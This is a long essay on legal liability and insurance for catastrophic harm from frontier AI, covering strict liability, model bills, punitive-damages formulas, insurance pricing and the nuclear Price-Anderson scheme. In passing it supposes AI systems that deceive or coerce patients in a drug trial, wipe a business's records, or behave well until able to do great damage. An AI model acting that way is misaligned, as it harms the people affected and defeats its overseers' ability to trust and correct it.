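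Another factor is whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. In January 1979 a railway tank car near Chicago leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, and the railway spent about $981,000 cleaning up. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that careful people can keep acrylonitrile inside a tank car, so negligence law was adequate. An AI developer could not rely on that reasoning so easily. Arguing that nobody could have prevented its agent's behaviour would answer a negligence claim but would also support holding the developer strictly liable.

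Frontier AI might be too common to count as an abnormally dangerous activity, the category that carries strict liability. Weil considers training a frontier model clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing. But the third Restatement treats supplying gas and electricity as common, even if one company does all of it, because the pipes and wires reach most buildings. A judge who defined the activity as supplying AI rather than training it could treat frontier models the same way. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous capabilities will become less unusual as more developers, including foreign ones, acquire them. Common usage would rule out this form of strict liability under the third Restatement, but it is only one factor under the second.

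The last two factors are whether the activity suits its location and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. Location matters for explosives in a city but matters little for software that runs in thousands of offices. AI's value to the community probably favours the developer.

Strict liability of this kind covers only physical harm, so a business that lost just its records would probably get nothing. Courts have also generally refused to apply it to companies that sell dangerous things for others to use, such as guns. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers looks more like a company that blasts with explosives, so courts may be more willing to hold it strictly liable than a developer that publishes its model's weights, which looks more like a gun maker.

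Judges, not juries, decide this question, as Weil explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). So a state's highest court could settle it for every developer at once. A claimant would have a reasonable argument under the second edition of the Restatement of Torts and a weaker one under the third.

### A model bill for catastrophes

A legislature could settle the matter without waiting for a court. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for the states from July 2026, declares it abnormally dangerous to develop, train and release a frontier model. The developer would pay for any catastrophic harm its model caused, regardless of fault. It could not argue that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly, and even an excellent safety case would be no defence. Harm would count as catastrophic if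 it included any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

Illinois's SB 3444 would have used similar thresholds to protect developers, but here they help victims. If a cyberattack caused $1.1 billion in damage, the victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but if it caused $900 million, they would. The infrastructure threshold has no number, so lawyers could argue for years about whether a two-hour power cut was "significant".

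The bill adds up the harm from all of a developer's models over any 12 months, so 100 deaths in separate events would qualify. Someone who sued over the thirtieth death could not yet know whether the Act applied. But victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue, which should usually be long enough to find out.

If several frontier developers contributed to a model, the victims could collect full damages from any one of them. Suppose developer A trains a model, developer B turns it into an agent, and the agent causes $2 billion of damage, for which A is 25% responsible and B is 75% responsible. The victims can collect the full $2 billion from A, which can then try to recover $1.5 billion from B.

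The result is harsher for A if B is a start-up that has never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The bill would then exempt B, though victims could still sue B for negligence. The bill would also void any contract in which B had promised to reimburse A, so A could end up paying for B's mistakes. The institute's reason is that developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses that can do little to test the models. That is a fair objection to a contract a developer imposes on a florist, but less so to a contract with a start-up that retrained the model itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion bill, would instead allow joint liability across the whole chain of companies.

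A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any use or modified version of the model for five years. The bill does not say whether this rule replaces the general one or adds to it. If it replaces the general rule, a developer would face less liability for publishing a model than for hosting it, because that rule has no five-year limit and does not require the harm to be foreseeable. A legislature would need to fix that.

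States could still pass such a law if Congress enacted the SAFE AI Act as its sponsors describe it. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling", with civil penalties for violations, and mentioned no compensation for victims. A civil penalty goes to the government, and a developer that had followed every rule would not owe one. If an unchecked step in that developer's safety argument failed, victims would have to seek compensation under other law.

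A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released in March 2026 would give victims far more. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* explains that developers would face strict liability as well as negligence and warranty claims. The harms listed in the draft include financial loss, damage to reputation and psychological anguish, so it could cover the business whose records the office agent wiped.

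### Paying for a disaster that did not happen

None of these rules can make a developer pay for the worst catastrophes, because the developer would not have enough money and there might be no working court left to order payment. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes imposing that liability before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes an accident small enough to compensate, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer had also risked.

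Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some, who fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, perhaps because the system has narrow goals or does not plan far ahead. But the developer presumably thought the system was safe, and could not have been confident that any failure would be this limited.

Weil sets out a formula for the added award in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

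added award = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate, which is $10 million in the example. CP is the compensation this claimant receives. CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected when it released the model. EP measures how closely this kind of accident is tied to the catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure across all compensable accidents.

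Suppose the model can cause only one kind of compensable accident, so EP and EA are equal. The accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening and would cost $50 million. CT is then $500,000, CP ÷ CT is 100, and the added award is $1 billion. The developer has a 1 in 100 chance of having to pay that award, so its expected payment is $10 million, which equals N. If the accident cost $5 million instead, CP and CT would both be one-tenth as large and the added award would still be $1 billion. With one kind of accident, the formula divides N by the accident's probability, whatever the accident's size.

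Weil also suggests that a court could calculate CT from the harm the system has actually done. That works if accidents are common, because the actual total will be close to the expected one, but not if they are rare. In the example, CT would become $50 million and the added award only $10 million, so the developer would expect to pay $100,000, a hundredth of the risk it created. Courts would have to use the expected harm instead.

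The last part of the formula makes the added award larger for accidents that resemble the catastrophe. Suppose the model might deceive people or might make arithmetic mistakes, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $50 million accident. Precautions that halve the deception also halve the risk of catastrophe, which gives an EP of 1. Precautions that halve the arithmetic mistakes cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, which gives an EP of 0.2. The average EP is 0.6, so the added award is about $833 million for a deception accident and $167 million for an arithmetic accident. The developer still expects to pay $10 million in added awards.

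Developers might respond by preventing the small accidents while leaving the catastrophe as likely as before. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and wants courts to give great weight to how closely each accident is tied to the catastrophe. Dividing by the accident's probability also helps. If the developer cuts the chance of the accident to 1 in 1,000 but N stays the same, the award rises to $10 billion and the expected payment is unchanged. But a developer that eliminates the small accidents pays nothing. Weil concedes in a piece for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with catastrophes that are unlikely to give warning. A catastrophe caused by a model that behaved well until it could do great damage would be one example.

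### The single-digit limit

American courts could not make a $1 billion award like this today. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil would drop that requirement. A legislature could do so by statute, but it could not override by statute the constitutional limit on punitive damages that the Supreme Court set out in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003).

In 1981 Curtis Campbell caused a fatal crash in Utah. His insurer, State Farm, refused to settle for the $50,000 his policy covered, and the judgment against him at trial was more than three times that amount. Campbell later sued State Farm for bad faith and won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court overturned the punitive award, saying that few such awards would be constitutional if they went far beyond a single-digit multiple of the compensation.

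A limit of nine times compensation would cap punitive damages for a $50 million accident at $450 million. With a 1 in 100 chance of the accident, the developer would expect to pay $4.5 million in punitive damages instead of $10 million. For a $1 million accident, the limit would be $9 million, and the developer would expect to pay only $90,000. Weil's method would therefore lose most of its effect in the least harmful accidents, which are the best ones to learn from.

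The Supreme Court has sometimes considered potential harm when reviewing punitive damages. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the claimant millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the case, which would exclude nearly everyone hurt by a $10 trillion catastrophe. A legislature might make the developer pay the government instead, but the Constitution also prohibits excessive fines.

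### Who supplies the probability?

Weil expects each side to call experts, and the jury to choose a figure that a reasonable person could have reached when the developer released the model. Evaluators would list the ways the model might cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the model could do it and the chance that it would if it could. If these are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, multiplying them gives 1 in a million. The total across all the listed ways is a minimum, because the evaluators may have missed something.

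The 1 in 10,000 estimate is the same kind of guess that made the safety case doubtful, since it depends on how a model behaves outside its tests. The jury also needs the probability of the accident that happened. The table shows the added award for a $10 trillion catastrophe, assuming there is one kind of accident.

| Chance of the catastrophe | Accident had a 1 in 10 chance | Accident had a 1 in 100 chance | Accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance |
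|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |

Weil told AXRP that juries do not have to be precise. If their awards are roughly right on average, a developer that thinks ahead will expect to pay for about as much risk as it creates. This is true when juries make mistakes about the catastrophe, because those cancel out, but not when they misjudge the accident's probability, because the formula divides by it. If that probability is really 1%, but half of juries say 0.5% and half say 1.5%, the average award is about $1.33 billion instead of $1 billion.

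Jurors may not be right on average either. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, describes an experiment about a city's flood precautions. Three quarters of the people who judged the precautions in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify doing more, but most of those who knew that a flood had happened called the city negligent. Under Weil's formula, hindsight could lower an award if jurors decided that the accident had always been likely, or raise it if they decided that the world had narrowly escaped a catastrophe.

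These problems do not make zero a better estimate. Awarding no punitive damages in effect assumes that the probability of a catastrophe is zero, which nobody has shown either. But an award that could reasonably be $100 million or $10 billion does little to help a developer decide how much to spend on safety.

### Charging before anyone is hurt

A charge on release could apply before any accident, and it would not be subject to the limit on punitive damages because it is not a punishment. Economists use the term "Pigouvian tax" for a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. Weil mentions such taxes as a better tool than lawsuits for pollution, which harms too many people for each to sue.

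The US government has charged companies for risk in other industries. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, it began charging oil companies a few cents a barrel for a fund to deal with spills. Careful and careless companies paid the same rate, so the charge gave them no reason to buy better ships. Since 1993, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, has charged riskier banks more, giving banks a reason to be careful. The corporation can check its risk estimates against hundreds of bank failures, but a regulator pricing the risk of AI catastrophes would have no past catastrophes to check against.

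Since the regulator doesn't know the risk, it could start from a pessimistic estimate and let the developer argue for a lower one. Suppose the starting estimate is 1 in 100,000, so the charge is $100 million. If the developer shows that the chance is 1 in 1 million, it pays $10 million. It therefore has a reason to spend up to $90 million on finding out. The prospect of paying damages after an accident can discourage a developer from investigating, but under this charge, not knowing the risk costs it money immediately. If no test can settle the question, the developer pays the higher charge or releases a less capable model.

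The starting figure would still be arbitrary, and developers would lobby to lower it. A developer that had paid $100 million might also expect protection from lawsuits. Legislators should refuse, because the charge covers only the catastrophe and not the smaller accidents. Developers should pay before they give a model access to real systems, including their own, because a charge on release would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test.

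### How much, as well as how carefully

The economist Steven Shavell set out the best-known argument for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A negligence rule gives people a reason to be careful, but careful people don't pay for the harm they still cause, so they have no reason to do less of the activity. Under strict liability they pay for that harm too, so they consider how much of the activity to do as well as how carefully to do it.

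Suppose each new customer of the office agent brings the developer $200 a month in profit but exposes outsiders to an expected loss of $300 a month, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, a developer that takes those precautions pays none of the $300, so it keeps adding customers even though each does $100 a month more harm than good. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay the $300, so it stops adding customers.

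Ramakrishnan illustrates the point with a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the shops because it is prettier. The extra distance endangers pedestrians for little benefit, but hardly any judge would let a jury call the driver careless for choosing that route. Weil thinks courts would be equally unable to question a decision to build dangerous AI. Ramakrishnan replies that society does not tolerate releasing dangerous AI in the way it tolerates driving.

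That reply to Weil works for the decision to release a model, but not for the decision about how widely to release it. A jury can understand the claim that a developer should have kept an agent off the market, but it has no good way to decide that 50,000 customers would have been reasonable and 100,000 were too many.

Shavell argued in a 2018 article that the common-usage condition is a mistake, because it removes strict liability from an activity just when many people have taken it up. His argument also affects how a charge should be designed. A developer that makes a single $10 million payment has no reason to limit its number of customers afterwards. Charging it $100 per customer would raise the same amount from 100,000 customers and give it that reason.

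### Misuse by others

Ramakrishnan's first objection to strict liability concerns misuse. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, and another that makes email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for both crimes, though it had only built useful tools. He also imagines a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If the developer had to pay for the university's errors, it would be less willing to share the model.

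Courts have sometimes imposed strict liability for other people's crimes. In 1973 thieves broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage and blew up about 80,000 pounds of explosives to hide what they had taken. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), Alaska's Supreme Court held the owner strictly liable for damage to nearby buildings. By the same reasoning, a developer might be liable if criminals stole a model that could carry out cyberattacks on its own. The reasoning is harder to apply to an email tool, whose danger, unlike that of explosives, depends on who has it.

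Weil and others would therefore limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. Attacking a power grid without human help presumably would, but finding flaws in complicated software might not, and finding them in simple software probably would not. These capabilities differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to do. He thinks a court that has to judge likely harm might as well apply negligence law, which considers it directly.

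The Future of Life Institute avoids that problem by classifying the harm instead of the capability. Its bill would not cover the beginner who empties one wallet. But if a criminal used the email tool to do $1.1 billion of damage, the developer would be liable for an ordinary feature. A better rule would impose liability only if the harm was catastrophic and the developer's own safety framework, or a regulator, had already listed the capability as dangerous. Courts would then not have to decide which capabilities are dangerous after the accident, though developers would have a reason to keep their lists short.

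### Benefits the developer cannot capture

Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm it does, but the developer cannot charge for all the good. Suppose each customer's use of the office agent also saves other businesses $400 a month, and those businesses pay nothing for it. Adding a customer would then do $300 more good than harm, but under strict liability the developer would still stop adding customers at the same point.

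Ramakrishnan applies this to medicine. A chatbot that gives plausible diagnoses will sometimes be wrong, and some patients will die as a result. Suppose that in 100,000 consultations it saves 50 lives and causes 10 deaths. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American regulators use, the benefit is $500 million and the harm is $100 million. If the developer charges $20 a consultation, it earns only $2 million, so strict liability for the 10 deaths would force it to withdraw the chatbot.

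Even a law aimed at catastrophes could have this effect. Because the model bill adds up separate deaths, a general-purpose chatbot that gave a million such consultations in a year would reach the threshold of 100 deaths, even though it had saved 500 people. Counting only deaths from a single event would prevent this, but it would also excuse an AI model that killed people steadily without saving anyone.

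An old reply is that a business that cannot pay for the damage it does should close. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam engine on a public road burned a farmer's haystack. The English judge said that an engine whose earnings could not cover such damage was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". Ramakrishnan answers that real markets sometimes suppress the wrong things, and that liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market.

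Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise the benefits. In principle this is the best solution, because the developer would then take account of both harms and benefits. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change how a developer trains its model to answer a particular question. If an answer could lead to a lawsuit, the developer still gains by having the model refuse. The government would have to subsidise particular kinds of answer, and no legislature is likely to do that soon.

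The objection is strong for everyday uses but weaker for catastrophic ones. Few people outside the developer benefit when a model will help anyone design a dangerous pathogen. Cyberattacks are harder to judge, because the ability to find security flaws also helps people fix them. Ramakrishnan himself is open to a narrow form of strict liability for flagrant malfunctions, such as a chatbot that supports a user's psychotic delusions. Such malfunctions are usually a sign of carelessness, so a developer could usually avoid them without giving up anything useful.

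### Uncertain causation

Under any of these rules, a claimant has to prove that the model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could make this harder, because judges often relax the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital told a woman to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Nobody could show directly that the overdose caused the disease. The appeals court allowed the inference that it did, because the risk of such harm was what made the overdose careless. If claimants no longer had to show carelessness, judges might be less willing to accept weak evidence of causation and dismiss more cases.

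Weil argues the opposite, because strict liability removes the hardest thing for victims to prove, which is that the developer's carelessness caused their accident. In the earlier example of four accidents, one of which careful testing would have prevented, all four victims lost their negligence claims. Under strict liability all four win, because they need only show that the agent caused the accident. The developer then pays for four accidents when its carelessness caused one, which is what strict liability is meant to do.

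Courts have also relaxed the requirement to prove causation when there was little evidence that the defendant had been careless. As Ramakrishnan notes, they did so most often in asbestos cases, because few workers could prove whose fibres had caused their cancer. Many of those claims relied on strict product liability, but courts often had to decide whether the manufacturer had given an adequate warning, which is close to deciding whether it was negligent.

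Weil has the better argument when everybody knows which model was involved. If logs show that the office agent deleted the records, strict liability makes the claim much simpler because the victim does not have to prove carelessness. That does not help victims who cannot tell whether an attacker used a particular model, and in those cases Ramakrishnan's concern about less sympathetic judges becomes more serious.

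### The effect on open release

Strict liability could discourage developers from publishing models that would do more good than harm. Once several dangerous models are freely available, one more may add little risk while helping defenders find flaws and researchers study how models work. Suppose attackers use a newly published model in ten attacks, nine of which they would have carried out anyway with a different model, and defenders use it to stop three others. Publishing the model prevents two attacks on balance, but a strictly liable developer might have to pay for all ten.

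Strict liability could also fail to discourage dangerous releases, since victims may never trace an attack to a published model. Under negligence, the decision to publish can at least count against the developer, but Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability has no such penalty.

Nobody can test every modified version of a model before its weights become public, or recall the model afterwards. The model bill's five-year rule would make the developer bear the resulting risk and think about what users might do with the model in the years after release. But a model that was unusually dangerous when it came out may be weaker than dozens of free alternatives by its third year, and its developer would still be liable for any foreseeable catastrophe it caused.

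Charging developers when they publish a model might work better here, because it doesn't depend on tracing an attack. The regulator could base the charge on how much the model adds to what attackers can already do with other published models. Developers would then pay much more to publish the first model with a dangerous capability than the tenth. The regulator would still have to estimate the added risk, but it could at least compare the new model directly with those already available.

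## Can developers pay, and can insurers price the risk?

A victim can prove fault and causation and still receive very little, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. If a developer has $20 billion of assets and its model causes $200 billion of damage, the victims will recover at most ten cents for each dollar they lost. The shareholders lose their investment but do not owe the other $180 billion.

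Because the developer bears at most a tenth of the loss, the threat of damages deters it too little. If the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected loss is $200 million, but the developer expects to pay only $20 million. It would therefore turn down a $50 million safety programme that eliminated the risk. It would also gain nothing from a programme that halved the damage to $100 billion, because it would go bankrupt either way.

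The economist Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that such a company also gets a discount on precautions, because if an accident bankrupts it, the money it spent on safety would otherwise have gone to the victims. For a rare disaster the discount is tiny. On the $50 million programme, it would be about $50,000.

Oil producers seem to behave as the theory predicts. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examines a Texas rule that made producers post bonds to cover cleaning up their wells. After the rule took effect, some small producers with poor environmental records left the business, and pollution fell. The largest producers, which could already afford to clean up, hardly changed their output.

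### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company estimated that its assets and liabilities were each between $50 million and $100 million, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026), an automated news summary. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) notes that earlier in the year the company had settled several lawsuits over harm to teenagers. In December it still faced other private lawsuits and investigations by American states and foreign regulators, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

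A bankruptcy filing halts most lawsuits against a company. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, and most injured people share what is left with the other unsecured creditors. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the winning bid for the company's platform at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. If lenders and lawyers took $12 million of that roughly $52 million and unsecured claims came to $100 million, each unsecured creditor would get about 40 cents on the dollar.

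The buyer in such a sale normally takes the business free of claims against the old company, so the chatbots can keep running under a new owner that owes the earlier victims nothing.

In 2024, before Character.AI ran short of money, Google paid it $2.7 billion in a licensing deal, largely to buy out its investors. Garcia sued Character.AI two months later. She also sued Google, which joined the settlement. That gave her a solvent defendant, which somebody hurt by a start-up without such a partner would lack. But Character.AI was much smaller than a frontier developer, and lawsuits may not have been the main reason it failed.

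### How much could a frontier developer pay?

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November. Its annualised revenue (the latest month's multiplied by twelve) was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune. OpenAI has no profits to pay a large judgment, so it would have to use its reserves or raise money from investors, who might refuse after a disaster.

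*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Cristian Trout, 2025) considers which developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion liability. Trout chose that figure because it is roughly the most commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay. Many start-ups could not, but OpenAI and Anthropic might if their investors stayed calm.

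Trout concluded, with some surprise, that inability to pay is not the main reason large developers take too little care. Trout gives more weight to the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and competitors benefiting from any safety research a developer pays for. That seems right for a $20 billion loss. But a $200 billion loss would bankrupt many more developers, and victims need compensation even if a developer's inability to pay did not cause the accident.

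### How insurers set a premium

Insurance could provide money that a developer does not have. An insurer sets a premium by taking the expected loss and adding enough to cover expenses, profit and years of unusually high claims.

Suppose 10,000 offices each have a 1% chance of a $100,000 fire this year. The expected loss is $1,000 per office. Trout writes that insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims. An insurer aiming for 60% would charge each office about $1,667, or $16.7 million in total. It would expect 100 fires, costing $10 million. If the fires are independent, it would almost never see more than 130.

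Now suppose all 10,000 offices use the same AI agent, and there is a 1% chance each year that a single flaw wipes every office's records, at a cost of $100,000 each. The expected loss is still $1,000 per office. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion, or 60 years of premiums, in the other. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so the insurer would need to hold that $1 billion. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting the money at risk, the cost is $50 million a year, or $5,000 per office, so the premium would have to be at least six times the expected loss. An insurer with many unrelated risks could charge less, because the same capital would stand behind all of them.

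Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company that used an AI agent, but not a developer's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

Insurers would normally estimate the 1% in these examples from past claims. They have records of many fires but of hardly any severe accidents involving frontier AI, and the models change every few months. When a safety case includes an unverified inference, insurers have to rely mostly on experts' estimates, which can differ by a factor of thousands, and so can the expected loss.

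Competition among insurers adds another problem, the winner's curse. A developer will probably choose the cheapest quote, which is likely to come from the insurer that most underestimated the risk. Experienced insurers protect themselves by charging more when they are unsure.

Trout reports that insurers suggested a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a frontier developer would cost 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. If the chance of a full payout each year were 1 in 10,000, the target in the office agent's safety case, the expected loss would be only $200,000. Nearly all of the premium would pay for uncertainty and the insurer's capital. A developer that found a convincing way to test a doubtful step could therefore save a lot each year.

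### What insurers covered in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so an insurer might have to pay for an accident involving AI simply because the policy did not exclude it. The industry calls this "silent AI". In 2025 Trout found that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the small losses seen so far, such as those from a chatbot giving a customer wrong information. The policies were less likely to cover catastrophes, because insurers almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

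Insurers have since begun to exclude AI more broadly. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers under the name ISO, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which cover businesses for injuries and property damage. According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August. No insurer offered replacement coverage in the market where state regulators approve policies. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that the exclusion was on thousands of policies by September. In November *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading to policies for professional mistakes and warned that most customers had not checked.

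Insurers still differ in how they treat AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over the new AI exclusions. Suppose a shop uses AI software to plan its cleaning, the software skips a shift, and a customer slips on a wet floor. A court would have to decide whether the injury arose out of AI. American courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour, so the shop might win.

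These exclusions matter to victims because the business that used the model is often the easiest defendant to find. If a small business has no cover for AI and the developer cannot pay, there may be nobody else to sue.

Some insurers sell cover for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy that pays if an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. The policy relies on that first measurement, so it would not help with a step that nobody can test. Frontier developers can buy only modest amounts of cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.15% of a $200 billion loss.

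### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can make a company less careful because the insurer pays for its accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout, who works for an AI insurer called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the company was taking too little care to begin with and the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

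By that test, insurance is most promising for rare catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers. Someone who loses power after a cyberattack can't respond by leaving the developer, as a dissatisfied customer can. Insurers also try harder when a single claim could cost them a great deal. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.

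Specialist insurers have done best, especially mutuals, whose customers own them and so benefit directly when there are fewer accidents. If an ordinary insurer pays for safety research, a cheaper competitor may win over the customers that the research made safer. Trout would therefore prefer a single insurer for the whole frontier AI industry.

There is some direct evidence that private insurance can reduce accidents. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied underground fuel tanks in Michigan, where a state fund had paid to clean up leaks. After the fund closed and owners had to rely on private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks, leaks fell by more than 20%. But insurers could inspect a tank's age and construction much more easily than they can judge whether an AI model behaves the same way outside its tests.

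Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, since cyber insurers have struggled to do this with their own customers. Trout concedes that premiums would depend mostly on crude measures, such as how many people use a model. Such premiums would still give a developer a reason to limit how widely it released a risky model, even if they did not reward careful testing. Insurers could also refuse to cover developers that lacked particular safeguards.

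An insurer can save money by reducing accidents or by helping its customers avoid paying for them, as when lawyers kept findings about data breaches out of written reports. Trout therefore thinks insurance works better with clear, strict liability, which leaves less to dispute. Under negligence, a single insurer for the whole industry might want to keep safety standards low, because courts compare each developer with its competitors.

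Insurance also does little if the developer is not liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that making insurance compulsory does not solve this. If a safe harbour meant that a developer owed its victims nothing, its insurer would owe nothing either, and the premium would no longer reflect the risk.

Insurers have also missed some risks. Before September 11, 2001, American commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then stopped offering the coverage or raised its price steeply. Trout's review of past catastrophes suggests that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have identified but cannot measure precisely, and badly with dangers they never considered. A developer's register of doubts would therefore help an insurer even if nobody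 could quantify the entries.

### How nuclear liability works

Nuclear power once posed a similar problem. In the 1950s, utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers had no accident record to price from. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current system.

The Act channels liability to the reactor's owner, who must pay for damage to the public even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The money comes in layers:

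| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance, which is compulsory | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, after the accident | About $15.8 billion, or $165.9 million per reactor |
| Anything above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress finds the money | No set amount |

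Reactor owners pay into the industry pool only after damages from an accident exceed the $500 million of private insurance. Each then pays at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years.

The private insurance is cheap. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the maximum payout. American Nuclear Insurers provides all of this insurance by pooling money from many insurance companies. Its engineers inspect the plants, and it charges more for those it considers riskier.

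The system worked well after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. No American accident has reached the industry pool, so nobody knows how smoothly the owners of 95 reactors would pay for another owner's accident.

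The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident, involving three reactors at one site, would be limited to $47.8 billion. Victims would depend on Congress for nearly half of their compensation. Japan had no cap on the operator's liability, but the operator could not pay that much, so the government had to help.

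### Would the nuclear system suit AI?

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers of frontier models would be strictly and exclusively liable for these events and would have to carry insurance. Making one company responsible for each model would reduce litigation. It would also help insurers offer more cover, because they would not have to set money aside for claims against several companies over the same accident.

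Trout would also cap the liability. Without a cap, premiums might be unaffordable, and a developer's assets already limit what it can pay. The cap should therefore be well above what the developer could pay alone, with insurance covering some of the difference. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

Critics of Price-Anderson call its liability cap a subsidy, because owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The subsidy's value depends on how rich the company is. Suppose the law caps liability at $20 billion, and a $200 billion accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. A developer with $20 billion of assets gains almost nothing from the cap, because it could not pay more anyway. A developer with $300 billion saves $180 million a year in expected damages and has less reason to prevent the accident. A cap the size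 of the nuclear industry's would therefore help the largest AI companies most, and it would fail Trout's own test for them.

Making only the developer liable has a drawback too, because a hospital would then have less reason to avoid giving the office agent far more access than it needs.

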